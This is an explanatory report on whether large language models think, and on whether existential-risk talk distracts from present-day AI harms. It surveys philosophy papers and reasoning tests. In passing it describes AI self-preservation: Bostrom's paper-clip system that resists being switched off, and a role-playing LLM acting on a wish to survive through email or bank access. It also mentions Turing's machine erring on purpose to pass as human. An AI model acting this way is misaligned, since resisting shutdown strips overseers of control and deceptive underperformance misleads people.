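# Whether large language models can think, and whether that debate draws attention from present-day AI risks

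## What "thinking" means here, and which risks are said to compete

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. They answer questions, write software and hold conversations so fluent that many users talk about them as if they were people. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems think or only produce text that looks like the work of something that thinks. In a second debate, researchers, campaigners and politicians argue over whether talk of thinking machines, and of far more capable future ones, draws attention and money away from harm that AI already causes. Some people assume that winning the first debate also wins them the second, usually without enough support for that step.

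### How a language model produces text

Before an LLM processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly records what the token might mean. Over many layers of calculation, a mechanism called attention uses the vectors earlier in the text to alter the later ones. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals; if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features.

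At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function by the name of softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The bat flew out of the", and suppose, to keep the sum short, that the vocabulary holds only four tokens. With made-up scores, the step looks like this:

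| Possible next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cave | 3 | 20.09 | 64% |
| barn | 2 | 7.39 | 24% |
| window | 1 | 2.72 | 9% |
| hands | 0 | 1.00 | 3% |

The program usually draws one token at random according to these odds, so it picks "cave" about 64% of the time. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. If the previous sentence had described a baseball game, "hands" would have scored much higher.

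Training repeats this step on existing human-written text. The model predicts the next token, and the training software checks which token really came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its calculation) to make that token a little more probable. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 1.4 if the real sentence went on with "barn", but would have been about 0.4 for "cave". Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can use enormous amounts of it. As Keller and Eisenmann note, it was a surprise that models with this one simple objective could solve a vast range of tasks.

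Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with suitable answers, and with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more frequent when they earn a reward. In the version with human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. More training of this sort produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Asked how many minutes lie between 9.40 and 11.15, such a model might first write that there are 80 minutes until 11.00 and another 15 after that, then answer 95. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, so writing the steps down can change the answer. The common description of LLMs as next-word predictors therefore accurately describes how they produce text but gives an incomplete account of their training.

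An agent is an LLM that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to take a series of actions towards a goal. The model writes a command as text, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text for the next round. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people fix its objectives and limits. The term is useful because it describes what the system does and leaves open whether it has intentions. Anthropomorphism, the subject of the review, is the habit of attributing human traits such as intentions or beliefs to non-human things.

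### Five words that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating thinking, reasoning, understanding, intelligence and consciousness as one thing. This report covers the dispute over thinking, reasoning and understanding.

Reasoning, the narrowest of these, means reaching a conclusion from information by steps, where the earlier steps support the later ones. For example, someone is reasoning if they know that the keys are in the red box and the red box is in the van, and work out from this that the keys are in the van.

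Understanding is harder to define, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that it has no agreed, rigorous definition. They report a 2023 proposal by Mitchell and Krakauer that understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, meaning mental models of the world, of oneself, and of how these fit together. They also report a 2026 framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that separates rival accounts. On an ability-based account, a machine understands chess if it plays well and passes any other test of chess one can devise. On a model-based account, it must also have suitable internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside the machine that carry information about something, such as where the pieces stand. A machine could meet the first standard without meeting the second, so two researchers can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the machine understands chess.

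"Thinking" is the loosest term. Here it covers any use of internal representations of a subject to reason about it, plan or solve a problem, whether or not the system feels anything.

Intelligence, by contrast, is a measure of how well a system performs across many kinds of intellectual task, and it comes in degrees. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Freire and colleagues treat it separately from understanding and reasoning, and cite surveys in which few experts attribute it to current machines. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. In a more recent survey of AI researchers, the median credence that systems with subjective experience exist was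 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

Not everyone separates thinking from consciousness. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) includes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that general intelligence requires sentience, and that LLMs contain no mechanism that could support experience. If she is right, showing that a system isn't conscious would also show that it lacks general intelligence. This section still sets consciousness aside, because researchers can test whether a model gets from premises to a conclusion but have no agreed test for whether it feels anything.

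### Why Turing changed the question

The British mathematician Alan Turing had the same trouble with words before large language models existed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?", but Turing dropped it within a paragraph. He reasoned that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, one would have to settle it by opinion poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

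The imitation game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with them. The interrogator tries to work out which is the man and which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In a later version, a man plays the helper. Typing hides the players' voices and appearance, and the questions can be about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which his imagined respondent gets wrong by 100. Later in the paper, he explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away.

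In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People do speak that way now, but others still contradict them.

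Turing's proposal was more modest than its reputation. Freire and colleagues stress that he never claimed that passing for human would logically guarantee thought. Nor did he claim that failing would rule it out, since he conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He also set consciousness aside. Professor Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He compared his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

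For most of history, only people could sustain a varied and sensible conversation, so conversation was good evidence of thought. Freire and colleagues argue that LLMs disrupt this link because they produce such language whether or not they have the capacities that accompany it in humans. Training also rewards LLMs for imitating human text, so an LLM that passes for human gives weaker evidence of thought than Turing could have supposed.

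More recently, Rajiv Shah showed similar impatience in *Can artificial intelligence really think—and do we care?* (2025). Lacking a rigorous definition of thinking, he concluded that the question isn't really meaningful. This goes too far, because evidence can bear on the question once someone says whether they mean ability or internal representation.

### The risks on each side

The word superintelligence comes up constantly in the second argument. Brookings quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a computer system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. This definition concerns only performance, so a system could meet it without being conscious, and perhaps without understanding anything in the model-based sense. A proof that LLMs do not understand would therefore not by itself show that superintelligence is impossible.

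Existential risk from AI means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from every other activity, and it comes to protect its own survival and treat people as a threat because they could stop it from pursuing its goal by switching it off. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of another danger, systems that could develop weapons "we cannot even understand". Neither scenario has happened, so the case for worrying about them must rest on argument and on extrapolation from existing systems.

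Present-day harm is damage that AI systems in use now are known to cause or contribute to. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. It also describes how other researchers extracted personal information that a language model had picked up in training. Making these systems usable can also harm workers, some of whom develop post-traumatic stress disorder from filtering the output of text and image generators.

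Some risks are neither present nor existential. A wave of job losses larger than any yet recorded, for example, would be a future harm that humanity would survive. Anyone who counts the articles or laws about each kind of risk has to decide where to put such cases, and the choice can affect the result.

### How the two arguments met

Bender and colleagues addressed both subjects in a 2021 paper. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings pieces of language together by probability, without reference to meaning, and set out the harms that follow when people take its output for meaningful speech. The subject reached the public in late 2022 with the release of ChatGPT, which Keller and Eisenmann call the first LLM that could hold a natural conversation. People then began to write about what such systems believe, want and feel.

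In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Elon Musk. It asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the media with propaganda and take over all jobs, and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

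The letter's first footnote cited the stochastic parrots paper as evidence of profound risks. Gebru and her co-authors replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They welcomed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected the language of "powerful digital minds", which they said exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build them. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses while real harms continue. Their charge that the letter dealt with none of the ongoing harms was too strong, since the signatories had asked for watermarks and for liability when AI causes harm. But the letter did not address the exploitation of workers or the taking of data.

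Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no claim about minds or thinking. In the press release, the organisers added that existing harms must also be addressed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. In the spring of 2023, then, each camp thought its own subject was getting too little attention.

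### What crowding out would mean

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk crowds out attention to present-day harms, meaning that more attention to the first causes less attention to the second. For this to happen, the two must compete for something scarce, such as a legislature's time, a foundation's budget or a reader's patience.

Bender and colleagues had made a related point about research in 2021, when they wrote of an "opportunity cost": hours that scientists spent measuring how large models did on language tests could not go to carefully chosen data or a wider range of languages. Working hours trade off almost one for one, but public attention is more flexible, because a newspaper can print more about AI overall and a parliament can address two dangers in one law.

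Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on AI in one year, 60 of them about present-day harms and 10 about existential risk. The next year it publishes 200, with 100 about present-day harms and 60 about existential risk. The share about present-day harms has fallen from 60% to 50%, but the number of articles about them has risen by two-thirds. Talk of extinction may have crowded out present-day harms, if editors would otherwise have run 130 articles on them. It may equally have increased coverage of those harms, if it made editors curious about AI in general and they would otherwise have run 70. Telling these cases apart requires more than the totals. One option is an experiment that randomly assigns some people to read about existential risk and others not to, then asks both groups how much present-day harms worry them.

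## Philosophical arguments for and against thinking in language models

Philosophers argued about whether a computer could understand language long before any computer could hold a conversation. Some of their arguments assume that the machine performs perfectly, so a better chatbot doesn't refute them. Others include predictions about what machines will get wrong, so the performance of machines since then is evidence for or against them.

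### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Any reader can tell that he didn't eat it, even without being told, and Schank's programs could fill in similar gaps. Some AI researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tested this conclusion by imagining that he ran such a program himself.

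In his Chinese room thought experiment, John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when others come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the incoming symbols "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers". With a good enough rulebook, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. He also answers questions in English, which he understands, and to someone outside, his answers in both languages look equally good.

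The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument as two premises and a conclusion. Searle uses "Strong AI" to mean the view that the right program is enough to give a computer understanding.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
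3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't depend on how Schank's programs worked, and he meant it to cover every computer program. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that LLMs fatally undermine the thought experiment. Their novelty alone can't do that, because a person could in principle carry out an LLM's multiplications with pencil and paper without learning any Chinese.

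The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the files of symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and files, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

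This answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing going on inside him does either. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejected that assumption. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole imagined the people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would describe somebody other than Searle. If the same program also answered in Korean, with a different life story, Searle would be producing the answers of two people, neither of them himself. If anyone understands Chinese here, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance is poor evidence that nobody does.

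Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, since the only reason to believe that something besides the man understands is that the answers are good, and he was disputing whether good answers are enough. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also finds it very implausible that understanding could arise from a person's rule-following without affecting that person's own awareness. They are right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But Searle claimed a proof, so his critics only had to show that the man's ignorance leaves the matter open, and they have done that.

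Searle's Chinese room argument also relies on our picturing a man with a rulebook of manageable size. An LLM needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a small model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion. A man who did one operation every second without sleeping would take some 440 years to produce a single token. It is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about such a process, although Searle could fairly reply that working faster wouldn't make the man understand Chinese.

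Searle's argument is about intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something, which is more than either the ability-based or the model-based account of understanding requires. He denied that even a program copying every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand, because a man could run it by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes. So neither a machine's behaviour nor a complete map of its internal representations could count against his argument, but finding out which physical processes give rise to intentionality might. Searle called this an empirical question and thought that something other than neurons might produce intentionality, but he proposed no test.

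Searle used the Chinese room to argue that running a program could never be sufficient for thinking. He did not claim that machines will always fall short, though people often cite the argument as a reason to think so. The room in his thought experiment answers every question perfectly, and he said that a machine could think, because brains are machines.

### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) expected the imitation to break down. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces their paper to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018 about whether a system can learn what language means from form alone. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth.

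Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them. In their notation it is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, and to understand is to work out i from e. If someone says "It's cold in here", e is the sentence and i may be to get you to shut the window. A listener gets from one to the other with the help of the sentence's conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever says it, and of knowledge about the speaker and the room. The argument then runs as follows:

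1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. Data of that kind does not carry enough information to learn the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller illustrate this by imagining two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say this about similar messages, and A is satisfied because she reads a meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who has only some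 sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, and it has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's plea.

The stochastic parrot argument extends this claim from what a model learns to what it writes. Bender and colleagues held that an LLM writes without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, so any coherence in its text comes from the reader. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can look inside an LLM for a model of the world, but it is much less clear what would count as finding an intention.

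Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, even "Paris is the capital of France" has no literal meaning when ChatGPT produces it. This is hard to accept because the sentence seems true whoever or whatever produces it.

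Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave the best-known answer to these arguments in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They note that some words, such as "unicorn", have meaning even though they refer to nothing that exists. They infer that meaning cannot simply be a link to objects, and argue that it depends largely on a concept's role among other concepts. Part of having the concept of an aunt, for instance, is connecting it in the right way with the concepts of a parent and a sister. Philosophers call this theory conceptual role semantics. It implies that an LLM has meanings if its internal states stand in the right relations to one another, and neither its training data nor the task of predicting the next token is enough to rule that out.

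The two sides therefore start from different theories of meaning. Bender and Koller hold that language gets its meaning from intentions and from its connection to a world in which we can check whether sentences are true. Piantadosi and Hill place much of meaning in relations between concepts, which text might well preserve. Each side's conclusion rests largely on its theory rather than on what anyone has found by examining models.

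Text can carry more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. Someone who had never visited a country could accurately map its towns from a list of the straight-line distances between them. But the list wouldn't show which way was north or whether the map was a mirror image. Similarly, a model might recover the structure of the world from text and still lack something that ties that structure to particular things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point about trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

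Conceptual role semantics has its own problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. The two concepts played the same role in his thinking, yet by "elm" he meant elms, because he had learned the word from people who could tell the trees apart. The example shows that conceptual role doesn't fully determine meaning, but it doesn't help Bender and Koller much either. If Putnam could borrow the meaning of "elm" from other speakers, perhaps an LLM that learned the word from their writing can too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply, so they have to explain why Putnam could borrow the meaning without being able to recognise an elm but an LLM can't.

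Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a testable prediction. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they meant their bear example as one such test. Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly. A defender can reply that chatbots are reusing the work of people who wrote survival guides, and that only those people understood the problem. That may be true of the bear question, but if defenders respond to every success only by calling for a more sensitive test, the prediction can hardly be tested.

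The premise about training data is also out of date. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Today's commercial models also learn from human ratings, and many learn from images and sound. In another of their thought experiments, a model studies vast amounts of code in the programming language Java but never sees what any program does when it runs. Developers now run the code that models write and reward the models when it passes tests, which gives them some of the information that the thought experiment leaves out. The argument could therefore be right about models trained only to predict text and still not settle whether ChatGPT or Claude understands anything.

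Some people think LLMs lack understanding because they lack a body. We know what a hamburger is because we have seen and eaten them, so perhaps a computer with cameras and arms could learn what the word means. Searle answered this "robot reply" by imagining himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more meaningless symbols. His answer has the same weakness as before, because his failure to understand the symbols shows little about whether the robot as a whole understands them. The embodiment argument concerns understanding of the physical world, and it can be tested. If bodies matter, models without them should make characteristic mistakes. Keller and Eisenmann report one such mistake, a failure to realise that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, but models often stop making it when the text states this explicitly.

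### Whether a thinker has to be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, took a different route to a negative answer:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore ChatGPT does not think.

Stoljar and Zhang argue that ChatGPT does not think, because if it did, it would have to be both rational and not rational, which is impossible. The form of this argument is unusual but valid. By "rational" they mean that a thinker's inferences are mostly correct. An inference is correct when its starting beliefs entail the conclusion or make it more likely.

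*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) explains why ChatGPT is supposed to fail this standard. Any beliefs it starts from would be about patterns of words, such as the belief that "Paris" usually follows "The capital of France is". If it concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing words with the things they name. It could correctly infer which word comes next, but then it would at best be thinking about words, not about France.

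This inference isn't obviously bad. Most people who write about the capital of France know what it is, so if they nearly always write "Paris", that is good evidence that Paris is the capital. A person who had read twenty encyclopedias could reason the same way. ChatGPT might also need a belief about how reliable writers are, but Stoljar and Zhang would then have to show that it lacks one.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise, that a thinker must be rational. Stoljar and Zhang had defended it by imagining a creature whose beliefs never supported one another. They thought it better to say that such a creature doesn't think than to call it an outrageously irrational thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that being irrational means making bad inferences, that a bad inference is still an inference, and that inferring is thinking. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's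 homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

They check this against three rival theories of inference. According to Paul Boghossian, someone who infers must take their premises to support their conclusion, and they can be mistaken about that. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum say that inference follows formal rules built into the mind, and a mind could have a bad rule built in, such as one that concludes it rained because the ground is wet and rain makes the ground wet. Cameron Buckner, who requires less for inference, describes lions that have learned to attack giraffes caught in a sandy riverbed, where they can't kick. A lioness who misjudged the depth of the sand would get kicked, but she would still have made a judgement.

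This argument is convincing for thinkers who make many mistakes, but less so for a creature that never gets anything right. We usually work out what someone believes by assuming that their beliefs are somewhat coherent. Without that assumption, it is unclear why the creature's mistakes would count as bad inferences rather than mere events, like the clicking of a broken clock. Gottlieb and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing the irrational, which reasons badly, from the arational, which doesn't reason at all. A rock is arational because it doesn't think, but they suggest that a mind could also be arational if it thought only by association.

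In association, one thought sets off another without any rule or reason, as when "Paris" brings "France" to mind. Mandelbaum gives the example of someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. The smell then makes them feel sick, even after they learn that somebody had poisoned the dish and the fish itself was fine. Extinction and counterconditioning do weaken associations. In extinction, the pair stops occurring together, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food arrives. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value, as when a shock collar makes leaving the garden unpleasant for a dog that likes to leave it. Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into a test. A step from one thought to another is probably associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and reasons can't. They then go through the ways people change what an LLM does.

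| What people do | Example | Verdict of Gottlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Train it on more text | A model that always continued "sleep" with "furiously" stops after training on Wikipedia | Extinction |
| Train it on human ratings | Raters mark down "that's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it | Counterconditioning |
| Change a setting, such as how randomly it picks tokens | Answers about Paris become more varied | Not a direct change to any one step of thought |
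| Chat with it | A user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not persuasion by reasons |

Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if LLMs think at all, they probably think only by association. They recognise that this conclusion depends on the last row of the table. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4, a model can answer 9, apparently by finding the rule "double it and add one". They admit that this doesn't look much like association. They reply that a model's parameters stay fixed during a chat, and that any beliefs it has would be stored in those parameters. Since one can't act for a reason without believing it, they argue, nothing a user types can be the model's reason for anything.

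This is the least convincing step in their paper. They count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as lasting beliefs, and a passing judgement might exist in a model's activity for the length of a conversation without changing its parameters. People reason from things they hold in mind briefly and then forget. The comparison with lutefisk also seems to support the opposite conclusion, because telling the diner about the poison doesn't settle their stomach, while telling a model that it has made a mistake often changes its answer at once.

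Both papers are about thinking in the sense of moving from one thought to another, which is close to what we have been calling reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues deserve credit for offering a test, but with their ruling on fixed parameters they dismiss in advance the observations most likely to go against them. Evidence about internal representations could still matter. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, for example, a model without sentence-like representations could not make inferences.

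### Arguments from mathematics

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) uses what LLMs compute to argue that they do not reason. An LLM can take in only a limited stretch of text, and its probabilities for the next token depend only on that text. Mathematicians call this mapping from text to probabilities a Markov kernel, which Højer writes as κ(y | x), the probability that the model gives to y after the text x.

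A system that reasoned would have to be consistent in two ways. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should leave the probabilities almost the same, and when y follows logically from x, the model's probability of y given x, κ(y | x), should be close to 1. Suppose that a model gives the right conclusion a probability of 0.97 when a puzzle is about Anna, but 0.80 when the same puzzle is about Priya. The name doesn't affect the logic, so the difference of 0.17 is a failure of consistency. Højer points out that training rewards a model for matching its data and never forces it to be consistent. Any consistency it shows is a regularity learned from the data, and he would call the process "inference" in the statistical sense.

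The measurements Højer proposes would be useful, but his conclusion sets too high a standard for reasoning. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people are inconsistent in the same way, making different decisions when the wording of a choice changed, so if reasoning required perfect consistency, people wouldn't reason either. Training could also produce a method of reasoning without guaranteeing one, since a step-by-step method might be the best way to predict the next token of a proof. Keller and Eisenmann attribute arguments based on the simplicity of the training objective to misconceptions about how optimisation works. Højer adds that even good scores on his measures would show only that the kernel is stable, so no behaviour could change his verdict.

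Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a different mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They offered a proof that learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed grows explosively as situations become more complicated. The argument is about ability, and leaves open whether a system with less than human ability thinks. The main objection is that the proof covers patterns of behaviour in general, while actual human behaviour may be regular enough to be much easier to learn. LLMs' progress on tasks that once seemed out of reach gives some reason to think that some of it is easier to learn.

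### Beliefs, pretence and role play

Freire and colleagues describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals because that is the most effective way to predict and explain what it does. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to study its circuits. Dennett thought that a system we can reliably and extensively predict in this way has beliefs in the only sense there is, and that it is a mistake to look for something behind the behaviour that makes them real. It would follow that LLMs have beliefs to the extent that attributing beliefs to them helps us predict their output.

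Searle had already ridiculed a similar idea, the computer scientist John McCarthy's claim that even thermostats could be said to have beliefs. Searle took any theory with that result to be false. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as a very simple case at the bottom of a long scale. His account fits the ability-based sense of understanding, and observations clearly matter to it. If the beliefs we attribute to a model changed every time we rephrased a question, we could not use them to predict anything and would have no reason to attribute them.

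Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds accept that talk of beliefs is useful, but in *Role play with large language models* (2023) they suggest that the beliefs belong to a character the model is playing. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has normally picked one, but a chatbot may write the same words in the role of someone who has picked an object, without having picked one itself. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

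Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They leave consciousness aside and argue from what LLMs plainly do:

1. LLMs answer questions, make suggestions and carry out tasks, and these descriptions are literally true.
2. Answering questions as LLMs do takes knowledge, knowledge takes belief, and acting takes intention.
3. Therefore LLMs have knowledge, beliefs and intentions.

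They also warn against concluding that an LLM can't believe anything because it is "just" a next-word predictor. A brain could similarly be described as "just" cells exchanging chemicals, yet it has beliefs.

Sceptics will object to the claim that LLMs literally answer questions. A recorded telephone menu also answers questions, in a sense, and nobody credits it with knowledge. Cappelen and Dever think LLMs differ from ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, because the impression of talking to someone soon wore off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with an LLM. Freire and colleagues object that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a model that stayed consistent might only be better at creating a false impression. Gottlieb and colleagues add that an ability can depend on inference even if the system as a whole doesn't infer anything. For example, our visual system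 infers an object's shape from ambiguous signals, but we don't make inferences when we look at a chair.

Role play describes some of what chatbots write better than it describes the rest. When a chatbot says that it had eggs for breakfast, it is obviously playing a part, and no amount of convincing detail would show that it had eaten. It is harder to see how a chatbot that correctly solves a new equation could be merely playing the part of someone solving it. Similarly, an actor who plays a chess master and wins all the games is playing chess. If a chatbot's pretended reasoning solved enough unfamiliar problems, it would be difficult to tell apart from real reasoning.

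A model that only pretends to have intentions can also do harm once it is able to act. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that an LLM playing a character that wants to survive could do as much damage as a person who really wanted to, if it had access to email or a bank account.

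## What tests of reasoning show

Most researchers who want to know whether LLMs reason set definitions aside and give the models problems to solve. Neither a right answer nor a wrong one is conclusive evidence of whether a model can reason. Linguists distinguish competence, which is having the knowledge or method that a task requires, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows long multiplication will still get some sums wrong, and someone who never learnt it may remember an answer.

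How much a test reveals about competence depends on its design. One approach is to give a model steadily larger and harder versions of the same problem. A model that solves the problem at every size very probably has a general method, since it can't have memorised all the answers. If its score drops at some size, it may lack the method, or it may have the method but make mistakes in carrying it out.

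Another approach is to alter a well-known problem, for instance by changing the numbers or removing the detail that made it tricky. A model that gives the old answer was probably relying on its memory of the original. If it answers correctly, it has handled that change but might still fail on a different one.

Researchers can also test models on new, unpublished problems. A model's success is then hard to attribute to memory, as long as the problems stayed secret and don't closely resemble published ones. Failure is weak evidence that a model can't reason, because most people can reason and would also fail a research-level mathematics problem.

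### Puzzles that grow

The best-known test with rising difficulty is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), where Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. They avoided standard maths tests because the models might have seen the questions in training. On the AIME, an American school maths competition, people scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but the models did worse on them. One explanation is that the 2024 questions and answers were in the training data.

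| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
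| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

For each puzzle size, Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and checked every move with a program. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each pair differs mainly in whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

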